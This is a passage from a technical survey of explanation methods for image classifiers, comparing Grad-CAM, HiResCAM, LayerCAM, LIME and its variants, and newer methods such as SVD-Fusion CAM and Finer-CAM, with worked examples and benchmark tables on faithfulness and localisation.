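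The choice of class also mattered. Some transformer heatmaps show only attention and are the same for every class. To compare them fairly with Grad-CAM, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the last layer's plain attention map (0.407) and not far from chance (0.512). Its insertion score fell from 0.637 to 0.528, compared with 0.505 for chance.

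So Grad-CAM's advantage in faithfulness came largely from its class discrimination. This makes sense because the test measures the probability of one class, and a map that mixes in evidence for the other two classes will pick the wrong patches to remove. The comparison doesn't completely isolate class discrimination, since the averaged maps also used absolute gradients where the originals used a ReLU.

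Poolpol and colleagues say the results also depend on patch size and on whether the probability is that of the predicted class or the correct one, but they did not vary either. They tested a single, moderately accurate network, so their ranking of methods may not hold for other networks, though their warning about fillings probably does.

### Measures in use in 2026

ADCC turned out to have a loophole of its own. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tried a heatmap with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It merely darkens the photograph, which the network can still recognise, and its complexity is only 0.5. If coherency is 1 and the probability does not fall, its ADCC is

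$$3\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}\right)^{-1} = 0.75$$

which is about what Grad-CAM++ scored on VGG-16. In their experiments on four networks, this map did about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC. ROAD gave it a low score. They therefore replaced average drop with ROAD in the formula and called the new measure ARCC. In tests where they knew the right answer, average drop agreed with it least of all the measures they compared.

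Some papers still use the old measures. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM but uses average increase as one of its three main measures. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer average gain because it detects Fake-CAM, but they also report average drop and average increase.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, leave both out. They report deletion and insertion, though they concede that these also rely on images the network has never seen. They add a randomisation test because a map can score well without depending much on the network. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, use the same combination of tests to check whether Grad-CAM's maps of signing hands reflect what their network relies on.

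## 2018–2026: What LIME's explanations turned out to depend on

Deletion and insertion scores depend on how a tester fills in the missing parts of a photograph. LIME's explanations do too, because LIME fits its surrogate to photographs with parts missing. They also depend on other choices that don't come from the network being explained: where the segmentation program draws the superpixels, how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the original, and how many samples LIME takes.

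### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME samples its altered photographs at random, so its weights are estimates. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for these values.

The formula is simplest for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a slope and adds up the results. Let $\lambda_u$ be the slope for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ the pixel's value in the photograph and $\bar\xi_u$ its value after LIME has painted over it. The weight of superpixel $J$ is then

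$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

This equals the drop in the model's output when LIME paints over the superpixel. The kernel width does not appear in the formula, so it affects an explanation only to the extent that the model is non-linear.

Deep networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them with a linear function. Its slope is the network's average gradient along the straight line between the photograph and its completely filled version. For this approximation, the formula gives the sum of the pixels' Integrated Gradients over each superpixel, with the filled photograph as the baseline. Computing this takes about 20 gradients, whereas LIME runs the network 1,000 times.

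They compared the two methods' top five superpixels on 1,000 images per network. An overlap of 1 means the lists are identical, and choosing superpixels at random would give about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three superpixels out of five. So even on a large network, LIME and Integrated Gradients measure related things, though the relation weakens as networks get deeper. When the lists differ, the comparison can't show which is more faithful. For a random forest, the relation disappears, because the forest's output changes in steps and its slope is zero between them.

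### Segmentation

The segmentation determines which pixels share a weight. In the linear formula, that weight is the sum of the pixels' effects. If one superpixel contains fur that adds 3 to the "tiger cat" score and part of a collar that subtracts 3, its weight is 0, and LIME shows nothing there.

Another problem is that each superpixel's weight falls sharply when a shape is spread over several, as in the earlier example of the shape detector. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if a boundary moves so that just the tip of the shape falls into the next superpixel, both superpixels get a weight of about 0.5, whereas one containing the whole shape would have got 1. The sum of the weights also shrinks, to about 0.31 when the shape is spread over five superpixels.

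Splitting a shape across superpixels can reverse LIME's ranking. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it finds a shape spread over five superpixels, and adds 0.1 if it finds a small mark in a sixth. LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for each model, so the sixth superpixel gets 0.1 and the other five get 0.06 each. LIME ranks the small mark first, although hiding it lowers the output by only 0.1 and hiding any part of the shape lowers it by 1. Putting the whole shape in one superpixel would correct the order. When a model needs every part of a shape, smaller superpixels give LIME better resolution but worse fidelity.

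### Filling

In the linear formula, a superpixel gets credit only for its difference from the filling. Take a bright patch of three pixels with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a model that multiplies each by 2:

| Filling | Contribution before | Contribution after | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own average, 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Black, 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

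By default, LIME's software hides a patch by filling it with the patch's own average colour. This would work badly for the classifier that recognised wolves by snow, because a patch of snow filled with its average colour is still white. LIME could then give the snow a weight near zero. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that a superpixel can matter to the prediction and still get almost no weight if it resembles its filling.

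Grey patches change more of the image but make it look unnatural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a freight car that a network recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391. In one of LIME's samples, grey patches covered the background but left the car visible, and the probability fell to 0.003. The network may have needed the background, or it may simply fail on images like this one, and LIME's surrogate treats both cases the same way.

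Grey can also remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and measured how often a classifier still named the right species:

| Filling | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3 |
| Blurred bird | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 |
| Random noise | 4.4 |

Painting over a bird in grey leaves its outline visible. Inpainting, in which a second network fills the hole with plausible content, removes the outline too. Agarwal and Nguyen write that blurred or grey birds remained three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but the factor for grey is only 1.5. Birds replaced with noise were the least recognisable, although noise looks the least natural, so low recognisability doesn't prove that a filling removed the bird cleanly.

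They built a version of LIME that uses inpainting. Across the three explanation methods they modified this way, they report similar or better results on three common benchmarks and less sensitivity to settings. Inpainting adds time, because each filling took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, or over three minutes for 1,000 samples. The explanation also depends on how the second network fills the gaps. When a square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter redrew the car, so the probability fell less. When it had to generate a background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. LIME removes about half of all superpixels in a typical sample, so the inpainter will often have to generate large areas of background.

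Apart from these accidental failures, researchers have deliberately built models whose LIME explanations hide what the models rely on.

### Kernel width

The clearest measurements of kernel width's effect come from tabular data, where LIME changes numbers instead of painting over patches of an image. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) explained three kinds of classifier on five datasets, using six widths. One dataset describes wines with 13 measurements each. The figures below are root mean squared errors between the surrogate's output and a neural network's probability, so 0 would be a perfect fit. LEMON, a variant from 2023, keeps LIME's linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood that the width defines.

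| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default here) | 0.499 | 0.273 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 |

LIME's error grows almost thirteenfold from the narrowest kernel to the widest. An error of 0.811 is worse than predicting 0.5 for every wine, since the error would then never exceed 0.5. This is probably because LIME draws its samples from the range of the whole dataset and only then weights them by distance. Shrestha and colleagues tested every surrogate on samples drawn as LEMON draws them, and with a wide kernel many of these lie further out than any sample LIME was fitted to. Some of LIME's error at large widths therefore comes from the way they tested it.

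A wider kernel sometimes gives a smaller error. For naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, on data about liver patients, LIME's error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.023 at 4.0. No single width suits every model, and a small error at a narrow width applies only to inputs almost identical to the original.

### Number of samples

Knab and colleagues point out that when a LIME explanation changes from one run to the next, the user can't tell whether the problem is in the model or in LIME.

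Suppose, as a rough example, that LIME takes 1,000 samples that all count equally, and the network's outputs scatter around the surrogate's with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each weight then has a standard error of about $2 \times 0.3/\sqrt{1000} = 0.019$. LIME would rank two superpixels with true weights of 0.05 and 0.04 in the wrong order in about a third of runs. With 100,000 samples this would almost never happen, but LIME would have to run the network a hundred times as often.

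The convergence proof doesn't help in choosing a practical number of samples. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and increases very rapidly as the kernel narrows. For 60 superpixels and the default kernel width, these two factors alone multiply to about $10^{40}$. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in practice 1,000 samples were enough for the shape detector.

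On tabular data, repeated LIME runs mostly agree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran LIME repeatedly on eight datasets and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of weights, where 1 means the lists are proportional. The averages ranged from 0.980 to 0.999. The lowest corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so large weights keep their rank but small ones can change order.

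Stability is also easy to get without fidelity. DLIME, a variant of LIME, replaces the random samples with a cluster of real training examples. Its stability was 1.000 on all eight datasets, but its surrogates fitted the network better than LIME's on four datasets and worse on the other four.

### Non-linear surrogates

When a linear surrogate can't fit the network, an obvious remedy is a nonlinear one. Shrestha and colleagues combined LEMON's sampling with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight pieces at points called knots. Their method, HF-LIME, had an average error 64.8% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement came from the sampling, since LEMON's error was already 47.0% lower than LIME's with a linear surrogate. The splines cut LEMON's error by 32%, but they take more computation to fit than a linear model.

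Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used neural decision trees. They fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples and rewrote it as a small neural network. They then replaced each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition and adjusted all the splits together by gradient descent. They explained a network with four hidden layers. In this table, fidelity is the share of variance explained, and stability is the similarity between repeated runs.

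| Dataset | Measure | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Fidelity | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| California Housing | Stability | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | Fidelity | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Digits | Stability | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | Fidelity | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Ames Housing | Stability | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

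An ordinary tree achieves about nine tenths of the rise from 0.297 to 0.960 on California Housing. On Ames Housing, the neural tree did worse than plain LIME. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate and changes the sampling, beat the neural tree there, scoring 0.913, and also on breast cancer data, by 0.825 to 0.785.

The neural tree needs more computation and, on handwritten digits, is much less stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may help by increasing the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. It would help only someone who runs the method many times and compares the fits, because a single run just gives a less predictable explanation.

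There is a further cost that the fidelity scores do not reflect. A linear surrogate's weights are the whole surrogate (apart from the intercept), so its score applies to what the reader sees. A tree or a spline contains much more than a list of weights, and reducing it to one number per feature discards the part that made it fit. For example, a spline can represent a feature's effect with two pieces that meet at 3:

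$$2\max(0, x - 3) - 2\max(0, 3 - x) = 2(x - 3)$$

The feature has a steady effect with a slope of 2, but the two coefficients add up to 0. HF-LIME combines such coefficients into one score per feature, and simply adding them would make this feature look irrelevant. A reader given the tree's rules avoids this problem but has more to read. Neither method's experiments included photographs.

### Faithful on average, wrong where it is read

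All the fidelity scores so far average the surrogate's errors over a neighbourhood, but people apply an explanation to a narrower set of cases. Someone who learns that a network predicted "tiger cat" because of the cat's head will expect about the same prediction whenever the head is visible. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) showed that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong in such cases.

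Suppose the cat consists of five superpixels, one of which is the head. The network gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9 if all five are visible, 0.5 if the head is visible but at least one other superpixel is hidden, and 0.1 if the head is hidden. Showing or hiding each superpixel gives 32 versions of the photograph, which all count equally in this example, and the explanation may name only one superpixel.

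1. LIME names the head, which has by far the largest effect. With the head visible, the network outputs 0.9 once and 0.5 fifteen times, an average of 0.525. The surrogate therefore answers 0.525 if the head is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden.
2. The fit is excellent. The surrogate is off by at most 0.025 on 31 of the 32 versions and explains 91% of the variance.
3. The one large error is on the original photograph, where the surrogate answers 0.525 and the network 0.9.
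4. The reader sees only that the head explains an output of 0.9. Among the 16 versions with the head visible, the network gives 0.5 in 15.

Koriche and colleagues call the average error over the whole neighbourhood the fidelity error. Their relevance error covers only the inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the original, and measures how far the model's output on them is from its output on the original. They also require the surrogate to match the model exactly at the original input, which they call anchoring. With plain squared differences, the example gives:

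| | LIME's surrogate | Anchored surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the head visible | 0.525 | 0.9 |
| Answer with the head hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fidelity error (all 32 versions) | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Relevance error (16 versions with the head visible) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both surrogates select the head, so they have the same relevance error, but only the anchored surrogate's fidelity error limits how large it can be. The anchored surrogate predicts 0.9 whenever the head is visible, so its squared error on those versions is the relevance error. Those versions make up half of the neighbourhood, so the relevance error is at most twice the fidelity error. LIME's errors on the same versions measure the distance from 0.525, a number the reader never sees. Its relevance error is 32 times its fidelity error, and the reader could not tell this from the fit.

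For an anchored surrogate that uses $k$ features, the general bound is

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the samples closer to the original. With five features and $\sigma = 1$, which changes about 27% of the features in each sample, the factor is 4.8. The bound works in one direction only, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere.

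Anchoring also changes which features a method selects, because the surrogate can no longer improve its average fit by getting the original prediction wrong. Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two anchored methods, using small neural networks and ten inputs from each of 16 tabular datasets. In all 160 cases, LIME's surrogate failed to match the network's output at the original input. On the Nomao dataset, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact anchored method, 0.190 against 0.227, but a much higher relevance error, 0.405 against 0.225. For a yes-or-no classifier, a relevance error of 0.405 means that the network changed its answer on about 40% of the inputs that LIME's explanation treated as equivalent to the original.

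Results varied a lot between inputs, and ten inputs are too few to draw a conclusion about any single dataset. But LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last, which is unlikely to be chance. More samples did not help. On all four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number, the anchored methods with 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000. A large sample makes LIME's explanations consistent from run to run, but they can still be misleading.

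SHAP's weights are anchored too, but keeping only the largest few breaks the match. Minimising the relevance error directly would be better still, but Koriche and colleagues proved that this is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently. They minimise the fidelity error under the anchoring constraint instead. Estimating the relevance of a finished explanation is much easier. For a LIME explanation of a photograph, one can vary every superpixel except the highlighted ones and count how often the prediction changes, as in testing an anchor.

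## 2018–2026: Changes to Grad-CAM for detail, faithfulness and class contrast

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's cells, even if the map affects the score differently in different places. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that the heatmap can therefore highlight places that did not contribute to the class score or that lowered it. Averaging can also hide errors in LIME, whose surrogate can fit a network well on average and still be wrong about the photograph it explains.

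### What the average hides

Suppose a filter responds to fur, and the photograph has a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. One fully connected layer follows, with a separate weight for every cell. These are the filter's feature map $A$ and the layer's weights $W$ for "cat":

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

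The filter contributes 3 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 8 to the score. The slope in each cell equals the weight there, so Grad-CAM averages 3, 0, 0 and −1 and gets 0.5. Compare its map, before the final ReLU, with what each cell really contributes:

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{Contributions: } \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM highlights both animals equally, although removing the dog's fur would raise the score from 8 to 12. No single weight could correct this, because multiplying a feature map by one number either keeps the sign of every value or flips them all.

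Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each response by the slope in its own cell and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Bigr)$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example this gives 12 and −4, and the ReLU then removes the −4.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a sum of weights times responses, plus a constant. HiResCAM adds up these same products within each cell before applying the ReLU, so a cell gets a positive value only if it raises the score.

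VGG-16 doesn't meet this condition because it has three fully connected layers, so neither method comes with a guarantee for it. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, where averaging the gradients loses no information, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. To compare the methods where they differ and the guarantee holds, Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI test, which used a vision transformer.

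On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, Draelos and Carin report a distance of 0 between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the network used. For Grad-CAM, the distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class. HiResCAM's distance is 0 by definition, because its formula also defines the locations used.

Their study with people is more informative. In it, 42 online workers compared Grad-CAM's and HiResCAM's maps for 250 photograph-class pairs. They more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object in 18. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, by 31.8% to 29.1% on the ResNet variant. So Grad-CAM's maps were more plausible, even though HiResCAM's were provably right for that network.

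Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never judge an explanation by its overlap with the object. They also show two chest CT scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had relied on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that cannot use the bottom of a photograph, so any heat on the map there is a mistake. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left 14 × 14 feature maps, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the fully connected layers.

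The top five rows of cells respond to pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) can't affect the output. The network still ranked the right class in its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the wall.

Each test image showed two animals of the same class, one of them in the unseen part. Taimeskhanov and colleagues stitched 100 of the images together from ImageNet photographs and produced another 100 with an image generator. They measured a map's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared values. A map's score was the strength of its unseen part divided by the strength of the whole map, so a uniform map would score about 49%.

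| Method | Stitched photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map because it takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class. Grad-CAM's 22.7% should be zero, though the error is smaller than it sounds, since it corresponds to only about 5% of the squared values. It arises because the filters respond to both the upper and lower animals, and Grad-CAM applies the weight from the upper rows to the whole feature map. Grad-CAM's maps changed as they should when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so a method can pass that test and still make this error.

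Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a smaller network that has one convolutional layer, pooling and one linear layer, and that ignores the lower half of its feature maps. With random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in every cell where the image isn't completely black, including cells in the half the network ignores. This result is weaker than it may seem, because with random weights a cell's value before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average has to be positive. The experiment is better evidence that trained networks have the problem.

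HiResCAM gets its perfect score because the slopes in the bottom nine rows of cells are zero. Those rows cover 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image cannot affect the prediction. In the remaining 37%, HiResCAM shows nothing even though the pixels can affect the prediction. Draelos and Carin's guarantee has the same limit because it, like CAM's, covers the cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels that each cell responds to.

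### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM

Grad-CAM++ addresses a different effect of averaging. Chattopadhay and colleagues give an example with three filters that each respond to part of an object, in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. In those cells, the responses and slopes are all 1. Grad-CAM averages each filter's slopes over all 80 cells, so a filter that responds in few cells gets a small weight. If a photograph shows a large dog and a small one, and different filters respond to them, the small dog may fade from the map.

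Grad-CAM++ sets negative slopes to zero and replaces the plain average with a weighted one, meant to give the three filters equal importance. The general formula uses second and third derivatives. For a network of ReLU layers it simplifies, apart from a factor common to all filters, to

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij})}{2 + g_{ij}\, T_k}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the slope in a cell and $T_k$ the sum of the filter's responses. In the example, the weights come much closer together without becoming equal:

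| Cells with a response | 15 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's weight | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM++'s weight | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM++ aims to cover whole objects and every instance of a class, which helps localisation more than class discrimination, resolution or faithfulness. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the complicated weighting makes little difference and that discarding negative gradients has the same effect. It also found that some software labelled "Grad-CAM" discards them, so a published Grad-CAM heatmap may not come from the method that Selvaraju and colleagues described.

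Score-CAM (2020) was designed for faithfulness. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it. The network's score for the result determines the feature map's weight. Score-CAM thus measures the effect of a large change, whereas Grad-CAM uses slopes at the original photograph. Ablation-CAM similarly measures the effect of setting one feature map at a time to zero. Both methods still use one weight for a whole feature map, which is why they too marked the unseen part of the image. They are also slow because they run the network once per feature map. On one graphics processor, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 7.5 seconds per image for Score-CAM and 0.9 for Grad-CAM.

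LayerCAM (2021) aims to improve resolution. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes it as HiResCAM with negative slopes set to zero. If two filters contribute 5 and −4 in the same cell, HiResCAM shows 1 and LayerCAM shows 5. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), LayerCAM's cell-by-cell weights let it produce detailed maps from early layers, where Score-CAM and most other methods fail.

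Discarding negative slopes reduces class discrimination. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced only the final classification layer of a brain MRI network with random weights. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.27 for HiResCAM and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, but 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM's maps thus stayed almost the same even though the network could no longer tell the classes apart. This looks like a milder form of the problem with Guided Backpropagation, which also drops negative signals. However, the test used LayerCAM only on the last convolutional layer, and LayerCAM was designed for earlier ones.

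### Layer depth and detail

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM's heatmaps get worse there because the filters are less specific to any class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so when it weights an edge filter's map for a photo of a cat and a dog, it marks the edges of both animals or neither. If each cell has its own weight, the gradients can pick out the edges that count towards "cat".

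SVD-Fusion CAM, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues published in 2026, builds on this. For each layer, it arranges the slopes in a table with a row for every cell and a column for every feature map. Grad-CAM in effect replaces all the numbers in a column with their average. SVD-Fusion CAM instead uses singular value decomposition to simplify the table, keeping only the one to three patterns that best reproduce it. It then multiplies the simplified slopes by the responses, as HiResCAM does with the original slopes, and averages the maps from a fine and a coarse layer.

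The paper proves that when such weights are used to predict the effect of small changes to the feature maps, the worst-case error depends on the distance between the weights and the true slopes. Grad-CAM's weights are never closer to the slopes than the best single pattern is, and they are equally close only if that pattern can be the same in every cell. In the fur example, the squared slopes add up to 10, and replacing each of the slopes 3, 0, 0 and −1 with their average, 0.5, leaves a total squared error of 9.

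By the same measure, HiResCAM has no error because it uses the true slopes. SVD-Fusion CAM deliberately gives up some of that accuracy for a more concentrated map, a trade-off acknowledged in the paper. On real images, the leading pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the squared slopes, and the first five together accounted for 63–69%.

They tested the method on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, using EfficientNet networks. The last layer's grid was 8 × 8 for the scans and 7 × 7 for the photographs, and the finer layers' grids were 30 × 30 and 28 × 28. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the brightest point lay on the target.

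| Method | Brain tumours | Pituitary tumours only | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 1.3 | 89.0 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4 | 5.7 | 91.4 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7 | 12.3 | 84.8 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 25.8 | 7.3 | 91.2 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3 | 27.7 | 94.7 |

Pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the scan on average, or 0.9 cells of the 8 × 8 grid and 12.7 cells of the 30 × 30 grid. Changing the weights cannot show where a tumour lies within a single cell, so the finer layer helps most with these tumours. On PASCAL VOC, the finer layer added 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the photograph, but only 1.0 for those covering more than 35%.

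Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells of the last layer. They argue that a target two cells wide and two cells high must contain the centre of a cell, where the map can peak. A target one cell wide and high would do that too, so the argument doesn't really justify a threshold of four. The rule has better support from measurements on PASCAL VOC, where two of three localisation measures were better with the finer layer only for small objects, with the change at 3.3 to 4.5 cells.

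The finer layer helped only with cell-by-cell weights. Fusing the same layers with one weight per feature map lowered the hit rate on brain tumours from 20.5% to 18.7%. With the last layer alone, SVD-Fusion CAM and HiResCAM are practically level on the scans, so most of SVD-Fusion CAM's lead comes from the second layer. HiResCAM also uses cell-by-cell weights and might gain as much from fusion, but the researchers tested it only on the last layer.

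Faithfulness did not improve along with localisation. On the brain scans, adding the finer layer worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510, while the insertion score stayed at about 0.85. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the known bias of removal tests against detailed maps. On PASCAL VOC, HiResCAM had the best deletion and insertion scores.

Every method was much better at placing its brightest point on meningiomas than on gliomas, although the two tumours cover a similar number of cells. A network may recognise a glioma partly by the swelling around it, which lies outside the outline that radiologists draw. A faithful map might therefore have its brightest point outside that outline.

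These experiments provide little evidence about whether finer maps stay specific to the class. Each scan showed one tumour, and the researchers explained only the predicted class for the photographs. LayerCAM had the highest hit rate of any existing method on the scans, even though its maps barely depended on the classifier.

### Contrast between similar classes

Grad-CAM's heatmaps easily separate a cat from a dog because the animals are in different places, but it is harder to separate two classes that could describe the same animal. The blue grosbeak and the grandala, for example, are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings, and for a photograph of a grosbeak, Grad-CAM gives nearly identical heatmaps for the two species. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that Grad-CAM's procedure is fine but that people have been using it to explain the wrong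 quantity. The blue body does raise the score for "blue grosbeak", but it also raises the score for "grandala".

Finer-CAM therefore explains a difference between scores. It runs Grad-CAM on $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The weight of each feature map becomes its weight for $c$ minus $\gamma$ times its weight for $d$. With invented weights for two filters:

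| | Blue body | Wing colour |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "blue grosbeak" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight for "grandala" | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Finer-CAM, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Finer-CAM, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 | 0.7 |

The map now gives the wing more weight than the body. The method needs only the network's score for the grandala class, not a photograph of one. By default, it uses $\gamma = 0.6$ and averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes. The grid is as coarse as before, so the map is "finer" only in that it marks a smaller part of the bird. It still can't show smaller details.

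The value of $\gamma$ affects what the map is faithful to. After softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, $\ln(p_c/p_d) = S_c - S_d$. A map with $\gamma = 1$ therefore explains why the network assigns one species a higher probability than the other. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the map explains a mixture of the score difference and the grosbeak's own score, which is harder to interpret.

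Zhang and colleagues tested the method by masking the most strongly marked pixels and measuring how much more the probability of the right class fell than that of the most similar class. They call this difference the relative confidence drop, and larger is better. The table also gives the deletion score, which is based on the right class only, and lower is better.

| | Birds-525 | CUB-200 (birds) | Cars |
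|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop with 5% masked, Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.055 |
| Relative drop with 5% masked, Finer-CAM | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| Deletion, Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Deletion, Finer-CAM | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The relative drop improved by around a tenth on all three collections, a modest gain given that Finer-CAM is designed to do what this measure tests. The deletion scores hardly changed, so the contrast at least did not make the maps worse at showing evidence for the right class.

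### Heatmaps for objects that are not in the picture

Finer-CAM also works with CLIP, a network that scores how well a photograph matches a text by turning both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing them. A user can therefore ask for a heatmap of any phrase. For example, a heatmap for "red epaulets" compared with "bird" marks the red patches on a bird's wings better than a heatmap for "red epaulets" alone.

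This freedom makes a failure of class discrimination easy to produce. If someone asks for "cat" when a photograph shows only a dog, the heatmap often marks the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the text embeddings. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", each of length 1. The embedding of "cat" is then $\cos\theta$ times that of "dog", plus a remainder at right angles to it. If a heatmap method is linear in the text embedding, its maps add up in the same way:

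$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{remainder}}$$

The cosine averaged 0.59 for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was never zero. A typical map therefore contains more than half of the map for any other class.

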